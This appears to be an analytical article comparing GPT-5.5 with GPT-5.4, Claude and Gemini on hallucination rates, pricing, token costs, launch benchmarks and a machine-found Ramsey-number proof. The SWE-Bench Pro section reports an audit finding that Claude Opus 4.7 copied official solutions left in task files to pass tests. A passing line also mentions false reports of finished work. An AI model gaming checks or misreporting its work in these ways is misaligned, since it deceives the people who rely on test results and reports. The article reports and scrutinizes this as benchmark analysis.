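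The effect is easy to reproduce. If each claim has a probability *q* of being wrong, and errors are independent, then a response with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

OpenAI's text does not give the underlying error rates or the number of claims, so this example uses made-up numbers:

| | Claims per response | Share of claims that are wrong | Share of responses with an error |
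|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 4.0% | 56% |
| New model, same number of claims | 20 | 3.1% | 47% |
| New model, more claims | 25 | 3.1% | 54% |

GPT-5.5's claims are wrong 23% less often than the older model's. If both models made the same number of claims per response, the share of responses containing an error would fall by about 17%. Five extra claims per response reduce that improvement to about 3%, the figure OpenAI reported.

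The example assumes that OpenAI meant a 23% drop in wrong claims, but OpenAI wrote that claims were "23% more likely" to be correct. Taken literally, that is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since 1.23 times anything higher would exceed 100%. OpenAI did describe a drop in wrong claims for GPT-5.5 Instant, a separate model it released in May. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports a 37.3% reduction in inaccurate claims on flagged conversations for that model. The 50% in the headline refers to medical, legal and financial prompts. Neither figure applies to the April model.

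The figure for individual claims matters most to someone who wants a single fact or will check each statement before using it. Someone who plans to send out a memo without checking it will care more about the figure for whole responses, because one false statement may cause trouble. By that measure, GPT-5.5 was barely more reliable than GPT-5.4 on these conversations, although its answers contained more information.

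OpenAI chose conversations that were especially prone to errors, so the results do not describe typical use. They may also favor a newer model, because the sample consists of cases where older ones had failed. In a separate test with more typical ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. It suspects that some of these were false alarms caused by how it removes personal details from conversations, which may affect the two models differently, and said it would investigate. The evidence on everyday chats is therefore mixed, and false reports of finished work are a separate problem.

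The flagged-conversation test also included no models from other companies. AA-Omniscience is the better guide for developers choosing between GPT-5.5 and its rivals if their product answers from memory. It is less useful for products that search the web first, since the model can then look up what it doesn't know.

### How later models compare

GPT-5.5's immediate successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same weakness. In July, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reported that it was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 but had a higher hallucination rate, so its net score was only a little better. The scores are fairly comparable because Artificial Analysis was still using the original set of questions.

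Later results are harder to compare. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades the answers, which had a small effect on scores. In October, it cut the test to 3,000 questions, removing those that had become too easy and 600 it had already published, and adding new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, and the company warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old.

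On this harder set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate among the models listed, 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies about 59 right and 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5.5 answered a similar share of the older questions correctly but got about 37 per 100 wrong.

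## Did GPT-5.5 cost more to use than GPT-5.4?

GPT-5.5 cost more than GPT-5.4 in most uses. OpenAI doubled the price per token, and although the new model often used fewer tokens, the savings rarely offset the increase. Artificial Analysis paid about 20% more to run its index on GPT-5.5, and a sample of real traffic showed cost increases of 49% to 92% per token. The main exception was for customers satisfied with GPT-5.4's best results, which GPT-5.5 matched on the index at medium effort for less than half the cost.

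### What OpenAI charged

Developers pay separately for input, which is all the text they send to the model, and output, which is all the text it generates, including its reasoning. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists these rates per million tokens:

| | GPT-5.4 input | GPT-5.4 output | GPT-5.5 input | GPT-5.5 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $2.50 | $15 | $5 | $30 |
| Standard, cached input | $0.25 | – | $0.50 | – |
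| Batch or Flex | $1.25 | $7.50 | $2.50 | $15 |
| Priority | $5 | $30 | $12.50 | $75 |
| Prompts over 272,000 tokens | $5 | $22.50 | $10 | $45 |
| Pro version | $30 | $180 | $30 | $180 |

Batch and Flex gave customers a 50% discount for waiting. According to OpenAI's *API Pricing*, Batch jobs run over a 24-hour period, while Flex responses are slower and capacity is sometimes unavailable. Priority offered faster, more reliable responses. Its price rose more than that of the other options because OpenAI charged 2.5 times the standard rate for GPT-5.5 but only twice for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro cost the same as GPT-5.4 Pro.

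The discount for cached input matters most to agents and long conversations. When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, OpenAI can reuse its earlier processing of that text, and it charged a tenth of the normal input price for the repeated part. The discount was the same for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, but OpenAI listed no cached rate for the Pro version of either model.

When a GPT-5.5 prompt exceeded 272,000 tokens, OpenAI charged twice the usual input price and 1.5 times the usual output price for the full session, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*. Sending 270,000 tokens therefore cost $1.35, while sending 280,000 cost $2.80. GPT-5.4 had the same threshold at half the price. *PEEK* (2026), a paper on agents that work with very long texts, used GPT-5.5 in only one comparison because of the expense. It mostly used GPT-5-mini, whose input cost a twentieth as much.

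### When do fewer tokens make up for a higher price?

Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.4 to complete the index at xhigh effort. Twice the price for 60% of the tokens gives 1.2 times the cost, which matches the 20% increase it reported. This calculation leaves out input, which also doubled in price. If a job needs the same input on both models, the cost of GPT-5.5 relative to GPT-5.4 is:

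cost ratio = 2 × (1 − *r* × *s*)

Here *r* is the reduction in output tokens and *s* is the share of the GPT-5.4 bill spent on output. With *r* at 0.4, the ratio is 1.2 only when *s* is 1, meaning the customer paid only for output. The index result therefore suggests that either output made up nearly all of the cost or GPT-5.5 also needed less input.

The amount of input can change the result. A job with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens cost $0.55 on GPT-5.4, with $0.25 for input and $0.30 for output. On GPT-5.5, the same input cost $0.50, and the output cost $0.36 with 40% fewer tokens. The total was $0.86, or 56% more.

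The two models cost the same when *r* = 1/(2*s*). A job that was all output broke even if GPT-5.5 used 50% fewer tokens, but the job in this example needed 92% fewer output tokens. If output made up less than half of the GPT-5.4 bill, GPT-5.5 cost more however much it reduced output. Without caching, this applied to any job with more than six input tokens per output token.

The table applies the same 40% reduction to five kinds of job:

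| Job | Output's share of the GPT-5.4 bill | Cost on GPT-5.4 | Cost on GPT-5.5 | Increase | Cut in output needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 output tokens, no input | 100% | $0.30 | $0.36 | 20% | 50% |
| One Terminal-Bench task | 80% | $0.32 | $0.43 | 36% | 62% |
| 1 million tokens in a typical mix | 69% | $2.18 | $3.15 | 45% | 73% |
| 100,000 input and 20,000 output tokens | 55% | $0.55 | $0.86 | 56% | 92% |
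| 100,000 input and 2,000 output tokens | 11% | $0.28 | $0.54 | 91% | Impossible |

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gives the token counts for the Terminal-Bench task, a command-line job. GPT-5.4, running at medium effort in an agent system called SPELL, used an average of 20,000 uncached input tokens, 49,000 cached input tokens and 17,000 output tokens per task. The typical mix of 70% cached input, 20% uncached input and 10% output is the one Artificial Analysis uses for the blended price in *GPT-5.5*. The last row could represent summarising a long report in a few pages, which cost almost twice as much with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5.4.

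### Why agents use so much input

An agent usually resends the model its whole history at every step, including earlier answers and the results of commands. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with eight earlier models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which each attempted 500 real software problems four times. Input accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. If the same was true of a customer's work on GPT-5.4, shorter output alone could not have made up for GPT-5.5's higher price.

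But a model can also use less input by finishing in fewer steps. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens to the history. An agent that takes 20 steps sends 5,000 tokens, then 10,000, then 15,000 and so on, for a total of 1.05 million. One that takes 14 steps sends 525,000, half as many. A 30% reduction in steps would therefore cancel out the doubled price of input.

Caching reduces this saving because the repeated text was already cheap. If all the repeated text qualified for the discount, input would cost $0.49 for 20 steps on GPT-5.4 and $0.58 for 14 steps on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said GPT-5.5 often needed fewer retries and fewer tokens, so some customers probably did use less input this way.

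Caching also affects how much a customer saves from shorter output. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), which tested later models than GPT-5.5, found more than 20 input tokens per output token in every setup, with most of the input cached. At a ratio of 20 to one, GPT-5.5 would still cost about 40% more than GPT-5.4 even with 40% fewer output tokens if all of the input were cached, and about 82% more if none were.

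Customers would find it hard to measure the change in cost with a few trials. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so a single before-and-after comparison could easily hide a 20% price increase or make it look like a doubling. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, models more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

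### What happened in real use

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, had a much larger sample. Summerville (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, looked at OpenRouter customers who had used GPT-5.4 more than any other model and then switched to GPT-5.5. He compared their requests from April 21–23 with those from April 25–28:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Change in median answer length | Change in cost per million tokens |
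|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | +92% |
| 2,000–10,000 | +52% | +69% |
| 10,000–25,000 | −32% | +51% |
| 25,000–50,000 | −19% | +62% |
| 50,000–128,000 | −28% | +49% |
| Over 128,000 | −34% | +85% |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* contrasts these results with the 20% increase found by Artificial Analysis, noting that the lower figure came from benchmarks, not real tasks. The measures also differed, since Artificial Analysis compared the total bill for a fixed set of tasks, while Summerville compared the cost per token. If GPT-5.5 had used 40% fewer tokens of every kind, it would have cost 20% more by the first measure and 100% more by the second. Summerville's figures don't include any savings from finishing a job in fewer requests.

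Summerville attributes the smaller increases on long prompts to shorter answers, but this can't be the whole explanation. For prompts of 50,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's median answer was only 188 tokens. An answer that long made up at most about 8% of a request's cost, so shortening it by 28% would save around 2%. For prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the median answer became longer, yet the cost per token still didn't double.

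A change in caching is a likely reason. GPT-5.4 requests with prompts of 50,000 to 128,000 tokens cost an average of $0.74 per million tokens, far below the $2.50 price of uncached input, so most of their input must have been cached. Ignoring output, about 78% of the input would have to be cached to produce that average, and about 87% on GPT-5.5 to produce the $1.10 that Summerville found. Only the later period included a weekend, so customers may also have been doing different work. A few very long answers could also have changed the average costs without affecting the medians.

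The study is still good evidence that ordinary customers did not get a 40% token saving on every request, but it doesn't establish how much more they paid per finished task.

The Decoder expected prices to keep rising as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public. OpenAI's later prices went both up and down. GPT-5.6 Sol had a promotional price of $4 for input and $20 for output, while GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10, less than even GPT-5.4. OpenAI also charged for storing text in the cache on all three models, which it had not done for GPT-5.5.

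### Subscriptions and coding tools

Subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan could send fewer messages with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed a limit of 15 to 80 messages every five hours for GPT-5.5, depending on the size of the tasks, compared with 20 to 100 for GPT-5.4. Each message used 25% to 33% more of the allowance, which is close to the 20% increase on the index. OpenAI said the model's efficiency allowed it to keep the limits generous.

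Subscribers who used up their allowance could buy credits. OpenAI estimated that an average message cost about 14 credits with GPT-5.5 and about 7 with GPT-5.4, with no visible discount for using fewer tokens. Business customers paid credits per token, and their rate for each kind of token also doubled.

Codex's Fast mode ran 1.5 times as fast as normal. It used credits at 2.5 times the normal rate for GPT-5.5 but only twice the normal rate for GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *Speed*. Because GPT-5.5's normal rate was already double GPT-5.4's, Fast mode cost 2.5 times as much per token on GPT-5.5 as on GPT-5.4. A customer who used 40% fewer tokens of every type on GPT-5.5 would still have paid 50% more.

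The largest increase was on Copilot, a coding assistant from the software platform GitHub. Copilot plans included a number of "premium requests", and each interaction with a model used some of them. GitHub (2026) introduced GPT-5.5 at 7.5 premium requests per interaction, which it called promotional pricing. GPT-5.4 used one per interaction.

That gap reflects Copilot's old pricing more than the cost of running GPT-5.5. GitHub was about to start charging by the token, and its *Model multipliers for annual Copilot Pro and Copilot Pro+ subscribers* raised GPT-5.4's multiplier to 6 from June 1 for people who kept their old annual plans. GPT-5.4's API price had not risen sixfold, so the earlier multiplier had probably been very low for the amount of computation the model used.

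### Choosing a lower effort level

The comparisons with GPT-5.4 on the index use xhigh effort for both models. Customers could spend much less by choosing a lower setting. Artificial Analysis reported what it cost to run the index at several levels, and later measured how long each level took to begin its answer:

| GPT-5.5 setting | Cost to run the index | Model with a similar score, and its cost | Wait before the answer began |
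|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh | about $3,400 | None | 39.1 seconds |
| high | – | – | 12.5 seconds |
| medium | about $1,200 | Claude Opus 4.7 (max), $4,800 | 5.7 seconds |
| low | about $500 | Claude Opus 4.7 (non-reasoning), $1,000 | 2.3 seconds |
| non-reasoning | – | – | 1.8 seconds |

GPT-5.5 cost more than GPT-5.4 at the same setting but less for the same score. The xhigh figure is calculated from Artificial Analysis's finding that this setting cost 30% less than Opus 4.7 at its highest effort setting, max. Xhigh also cost about 20% more than GPT-5.4, so the older model must have cost around $2,800. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-5.4's score for about $1,200, less than half as much.

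Moving from medium to xhigh raised the index score from 57 to 60 and nearly tripled the cost. Answers also took about 33 seconds longer to begin, which matters more in a live conversation than in an hour-long coding job.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched GPT-5.5's medium-effort score of 57 for about $900, a quarter less than GPT-5.5 cost. But Gemini did much worse on office tasks, so the best choice depended on the work. OpenAI's launch post said GPT-5.5 had the best results on Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Index, at half the cost of competing coding models.

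A change in the default reasoning effort could also raise a developer's bill unexpectedly. The API's default was none for GPT-5.4 but medium for GPT-5.5. A developer who changed only the model name would therefore have started paying for reasoning tokens, at twice the old price per token. To keep the old behavior, the developer had to turn reasoning off.

### How OpenAI kept GPT-5.4's speed

Since GPT-5.5 matched GPT-5.4's speed per token, a job with 40% fewer output tokens would spend 40% less time generating text.

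GPT-5.5 ran on Nvidia GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems, which each connect 72 graphics processors (GPUs) in one rack so they can work closely together. The rules Codex wrote for dividing up requests applied within each GPU, which has many computing cores and handles requests of very different sizes at once.

Before that, OpenAI split the requests on a GPU into a fixed number of chunks and shared these among the cores. No single number suits every mix of requests, because too few chunks can leave some cores idle while others finish a large request, and too many make the GPU waste time on coordination. The new rules divide the work according to the incoming requests. OpenAI reported a speed increase of more than 20%, which would cut the time needed to generate a given answer by at least a sixth.

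Nvidia's figures for these systems are much larger, but they don't describe GPT-5.5's costs. In its post about the launch, Nvidia said the GB200 NVL72 could produce tokens at one thirty-fifth of the cost of earlier systems, and 50 times as many per second for each megawatt of power. Elsewhere Nvidia gives nearly the same figures for the GB300 NVL72 compared with the HGX H200, a system from its previous generation of chips. That comparison is between hardware systems, and OpenAI has not said how much it cost to run GPT-5.5.

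## How did GPT-5.5 compare with Claude and Gemini on OpenAI's launch benchmarks?

In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-5.5 outscored Claude Opus 4.7 in 12 of the 20 rows with figures for both models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 of 16. Its largest leads were in command-line work, hard mathematics and finding details in very long texts. Claude Opus 4.7 did better at fixing bugs in existing software, using outside tools and answering expert-level exam questions. OpenAI left out Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model that few customers could use, which outscored GPT-5.5 on most of the tests that both companies reported.

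### How OpenAI put the table together

OpenAI ran its own models at xhigh effort in a research environment, and warned that ChatGPT's output could differ slightly. It took at least some of its rivals' figures from other sources. The results for one test, MCP Atlas, came from the data company Scale AI. Several of the Gemini figures match those in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which drew on developers' own reports and public leaderboards. Many of the comparisons therefore use scores that different companies produced with different software.

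Thirteen of the table's 37 rows have no figure for any rival. Some are internal OpenAI tests that other companies could not run, such as Expert-SWE, a set of long coding jobs. On τ²-Bench Telecom, OpenAI left out rivals' scores because those companies had adjusted the prompts. Two more rows compare GPT-5.5 only with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

A shorter table of nine rows stood at the top of the announcement. Opus 4.7 has a score in seven of those rows and trails GPT-5.5 in every one. All eight of its wins appear only in the full table near the bottom of the page. These are some of the main results:

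| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete jobs on a command line | 82.7% | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| GDPval | Produce professional work from 44 occupations | 84.9% | 80.3% | 67.3% |
| OfficeQA Pro | Answer questions about business documents | 54.1% | 43.6% | 18.1% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 35.4% | 22.9% | 16.7% |
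| MRCR v2, 512,000 to 1 million tokens | Find several hidden items in a very long text | 74.0% | 32.2% | – |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure information on the web | 84.4% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix problems in real software projects | 58.6% | 64.3% | 54.2% |
| MCP Atlas | Use outside tools and data sources | 75.3% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| FinanceAgent v1.1 | Do a financial analyst's research | 60.0% | 64.4% | 59.7% |
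| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer very hard academic questions | 41.4% | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | The same, with aids such as web search | 52.2% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

### Where GPT-5.5 led

Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5.5's 13-point lead over Opus 4.7 probably overstates the difference between the models. OpenAI used a harness built on its own Codex command-line tool. According to its launch post for Opus 4.7, Anthropic used a different harness, Terminus-2, and turned the model's thinking off. If OpenAI copied Opus 4.7's 69.4% score from Anthropic, as seems likely, it compared GPT-5.5 at its highest effort with a non-reasoning Opus 4.7.

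Test conditions can move a score by several points. OpenAI reported 75.1% for GPT-5.4, but Anthropic measured 68.3% when it ran the same model under the benchmark's standard limits. GPT-5.5 probably had a real lead, though. Artificial Analysis ran both models itself on a harder set of command-line tasks and found a nine-point gap.

GDPval measures the share of tasks on which graders judge a model's work to be at least as good as a human professional's. GPT-5.5 scored 4.6 points higher than Opus 4.7 but only 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5, claims a "new class of intelligence"* (2026) suggests that, if the test measures what it is supposed to, GPT-5.5 may not have been a major improvement for everyday professional tasks. GPT-5.5 had a larger lead over Opus 4.7 on OfficeQA Pro, 10.5 points, but Anthropic revised its own OfficeQA Pro results for Opus 4.7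 on May 4, so OpenAI's figure may be out of date.

FrontierMath is a set of original math problems from the research group Epoch AI, with Tier 4 the hardest level. Our World in Data notes that many of the benchmark's problems could take a specialist hours or days. OpenAI paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withholds the other 20.

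The percentages mean that GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 48 problems, Opus 4.7 solved 11 and Gemini solved 8. GPT-5.5's six-problem lead over Opus 4.7 could partly be luck. But GPT-5.5 also led on the much larger set in Tiers 1 to 3, with 51.7% against 43.8% for Opus 4.7, so luck is less likely to explain the whole gap.

The effect of OpenAI's access to the problems is harder to assess without a separate score for the 20 it could not see. GPT-5 Pro, an older model, showed no obvious benefit from such access, since five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved were among those Epoch had held back.

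Some of the problems also had mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a new version in June corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 12 others. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. GPT-5.5's 35.4% therefore probably understates its ability, but its rank above Claude and Gemini is more reliable.

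### Long texts

GPT-5.5's largest lead was on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find several pieces of hidden information in a long text. On texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, it scored 74.0%, about twice GPT-5.4's 36.6%. On texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, it did slightly worse than GPT-5.4.

Opus 4.7 was an unusually weak comparison on this test, scoring only 32.2% on the longest texts. Noqta reports that the earlier Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at 1 million tokens, slightly more than GPT-5.5. A customer searching very long documents could have got similar results from the older Claude model.

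Another long-text test, Graphwalks, fills the context window with a network of nodes, each labelled with a string of characters. The model has to follow the links outward from a starting node or list all the nodes that point to a given node. At 256,000 tokens, Opus 4.7 was about three points ahead of GPT-5.5 on both tasks. At 1 million tokens, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.6 instead. GPT-5.5 led by 45.4% to 41.2% on following links but trailed by 58.5% to 72.0% on the listing task. Anthropic corrects an ambiguity in the scoring and rewords one of the prompts when it runs the test, so small gaps mean little.

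### Where GPT-5.5 trailed

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini both beat GPT-5.5 on MCP Atlas, which tests how well a model uses outside tools. Scale AI supplied these figures, so they are less likely than most of the other results to be affected by differences between companies' test software. On FinanceAgent, GPT-5.5 scored 4.4 points below Opus 4.7 and about the same as Gemini.

In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.5 trails Opus 4.7 by 5.5 points on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam without tools, but in Artificial Analysis's run it leads by almost five. The prompt, the choice of questions and the grading can differ between runs, so neither result is strong evidence about which model has more knowledge. GPQA Diamond no longer separates the three models either. OpenAI reports scores from 93.6% to 94.3%, a difference of one or two answers on a 198-question test.

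### Did Claude memorize the answers to SWE-Bench Pro?

SWE-Bench Pro gives models problems from real GitHub projects and uses automated tests to check their fixes. Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points. OpenAI put an asterisk on this row to flag evidence of memorization, where a model may reproduce a solution it saw in training instead of working it out. According to The Decoder's summary of the note, Anthropic had acknowledged signs of this on some tasks.

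Anthropic had indeed said so, but it had also argued that memorization did not explain its gains. Its launch post for Opus 4.7 states that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 holds after removing every problem that showed signs of memorization. The Mythos Preview system card explains how the company checked:

1. A Claude model compared each fix with the project's official solution and estimated the probability that the model had memorized it. It looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, and it was to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
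2. A second check looked for long stretches of identical comments.
3. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic removed the problem for all of them.
4. Anthropic then recalculated the scores at many different levels of strictness.

At Anthropic's reference level, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three related benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic did find clear individual cases, including a fix with helper functions identical to those in the official one.

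Anthropic compared its new models with its older ones, so its analysis can't establish whether Opus 4.7 would still beat GPT-5.5 on the remaining problems, which is the question behind OpenAI's asterisk. The public version of the test has 731 problems, and Opus 4.7's lead amounts to about 42 of them. A filter that removes 8% to 15% would take out roughly 60 to 110, enough to erase the lead if Opus had memorized far more of them than GPT-5.5. OpenAI published no such analysis, as Buntz (2026) points out in *How OpenAI’s recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic’s gated Claude Mythos*.

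A month later, the startup Datacurve found a more serious problem when it used a language model to review runs on 30 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks, VentureBeat reports. The files supplied with each task still contained the official solution. Opus 4.7 looked it up and copied it in more than 12% of its reviewed runs, which accounted for about 18% of its passes. GPT-5.5 did not do this in any of its reviewed runs. If copying accounted for the same share of Opus's passes across the whole test, and Opus would otherwise have failed those tasks, its score would fall from 64.3% to about 53%, below GPT-5.5's.

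That estimate is rough because Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model and Anthropic may have set up its test differently. The audit also found that the benchmark's automated tests rejected 24% of correct fixes and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Errors of that size make a 5.7-point gap hard to interpret.

Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, is meant to avoid both problems. Its 113 tasks require about five times as much new code, and the files don't include the solution. GPT-5.5 scored 70%, GPT-5.4 56% and Opus 4.7 54%. Every model had to edit files through the command line instead of the editing tools it was trained on, which may have lowered some models' scores more than others'. Datacurve has a commercial interest in the benchmark's success, although it published the tasks and the full record of every run. Overall, there is little reason to think Opus 4.7 was better at this kind of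 work, despite its higher SWE-Bench Pro score.

In February, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, an older test in the same family. It had examined a subset of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

### The missing model: Claude Mythos Preview

Two weeks before GPT-5.5's launch, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it gave access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive work. Neither company compared it with GPT-5.5, but their published scores overlap on several tests outside security:

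| Test | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 77.8% | 58.6% | – | 64.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.0% | 82.7% | – | 69.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 46.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 52.2% | 57.2% | 54.7% |
| BrowseComp | 86.9% | 84.4% | 90.1% | 79.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 79.6% | 78.7% | – | 78.0% |
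| GPQA Diamond | 94.5% | 93.6% | – | 94.2% |

Mythos Preview had large leads on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Memorization is unlikely to explain its 19-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro, because Anthropic's filter changed the results very little. The differences on OSWorld-Verified and GPQA Diamond are too small to matter. GPT-5.5 Pro did better than Mythos on BrowseComp, but some of that test's answers have leaked online, and Mythos got 24% right even with no tools and no time to think.

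The near-tie on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are equally good at command-line work. The 0.7-point gap is less than one task out of 89, and the two companies used different harnesses. Anthropic also objected to the benchmark's time limits, which penalize models that think longer or generate text more slowly. When it applied fixes from the forthcoming version 2.1 and allowed four hours per task, Mythos Preview's score rose to 92.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 75.3% in the same conditions with OpenAI's Codex harness. For GPT-5.5, R&D World (2026) lists 83.4% on version 2.1, also with the Codex harness but possibly with shorter time limits. Mythos was therefore probably the better model at this work, though the margin is uncertain.

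Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* compares the overall difference with the usual pace of progress. On many high-quality benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about a month or two ahead of the trend on average. Its best result was on SWE-Bench Pro, where it was roughly three months ahead.

Whether Mythos belonged in OpenAI's table depends on the table's purpose. Its scores would not have helped developers choose a model in April, because they could not buy Mythos. Anthropic followed a similar rule when it launched Opus 4.7, comparing it with the best GPT-5.4 and Gemini versions available through an API. But Anthropic also acknowledged that Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

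OpenAI's announcement called GPT-5.5 "a new class of intelligence" and described several results as state of the art. These are claims about how far AI had advanced, so Mythos's published scores are relevant whether or not anyone could buy the model. Leaving Mythos out of the columns was reasonable, but a footnote would have given readers a more accurate picture.

### Tests of biological research

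OpenAI reported results on two biology benchmarks. GeneBench has problems in genetics and quantitative biology that would often take an expert several days. With little guidance, the model has to notice any errors in the data and any hidden confounders, which are outside factors that create a misleading link between two others. GPT-5.5 scored 25.0%, up from 19.0% for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 33.2%. On BixBench, which tests analysis of real biological data, GPT-5.5 scored 80.5%, up from 74.0% for GPT-5.4.

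OpenAI said GPT-5.5 had the best BixBench result among models with published scores, but the table includes no rival scores for BixBench or GeneBench. OpenAI also called the model a "bona fide co-scientist" that could speed up biomedical research. The GeneBench result fits that description poorly, because GPT-5.5 failed three out of four analyses and its work would need close checking.

The announcement also includes an example from Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory. He gave GPT-5.5 Pro a dataset of 62 samples and nearly 28,000 genes, and said the resulting report would have taken his team months. His account is good evidence that an expert found the model useful, but weaker evidence that the report's conclusions were right.

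### The proof about Ramsey numbers

OpenAI's most striking scientific claim was a new proof about off-diagonal Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(*k*, *ℓ*) is the smallest number of people that guarantees a group of *k* who all know each other or a group of *ℓ* who are all strangers. For example, R(3, 3) is 6 and R(3, 4) is 9. A Ramsey number is off-diagonal when *k* and *ℓ* differ, as in R(3, 4).

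In 1971 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked what happens when *k* stays fixed and *ℓ* keeps growing. *On the Ratio of R(k, ℓ) and R(k, ℓ+1)*, a three-page paper, proves that each number gets proportionally closer to the next:

R(*k*, *ℓ* + 1) / R(*k*, *ℓ*) → 1 as *ℓ* → ∞

The argument is a proof by contradiction, and it is simplest when *k* is 4:

1. Suppose the ratio does not approach 1. Then for some arbitrarily large values of *ℓ*, R(4, *ℓ* + 1) is bigger than R(4, *ℓ*) by at least some fixed percentage, say 1%.
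2. Take the largest party that has no four mutual acquaintances and no *ℓ* + 1 mutual strangers. It has R(4, *ℓ* + 1) − 1 people.
3. Pick any guest. The people this guest doesn't know can't include *ℓ* mutual strangers, because the guest would make *ℓ* + 1. There must be fewer than R(4, *ℓ*) of them, so every guest knows about 1% of the party or more.
4. A known technique called dependent random choice now applies. Choose a few guests at random and collect everyone who knows all of them. After removing a few people, this leaves a group in which every pair has at least *ℓ* + 1 acquaintances in common. The group is a tiny but fixed fraction of the party.
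5. No two people in this group can know each other. If they did, their *ℓ* + 1 common acquaintances would have to include two who know each other, and those four would all be mutual acquaintances.
6. The group therefore consists entirely of strangers and has at most *ℓ* people. But the whole party has at least about *ℓ*² people, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a fixed fraction of it eventually exceeds *ℓ*. This is a contradiction.

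For larger values of *k*, the proof splits *k* into two halves and uses the same idea. All the tools had been in the literature for years. The new step was noticing that if a ratio stayed above 1, the party would have to be densely connected, so dependent random choice would apply. The result answers Erdős's question but doesn't give the value of any Ramsey number or how fast the numbers grow.

OpenAI credited the proof to an internal version of GPT-5.5 used with a custom harness, while the paper credits "an internal model at OpenAI". In the announcement, OpenAI first wrote that the model "helped discover" the proof and then that it "found" it, so it is unclear how much people contributed. The result is not good evidence that a customer could have obtained the same proof from the released model.

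Two separate checks have confirmed that the proof is correct. OpenAI had it checked in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and stated axioms. Choi published another check, *Ramsey ratio in Lean*, that anyone can rerun. It is about 2,700 lines long, partly because Choi also had to prove the older results that the paper cites. The groundwork for the lower bound on the size of the party took about 1,100 lines.

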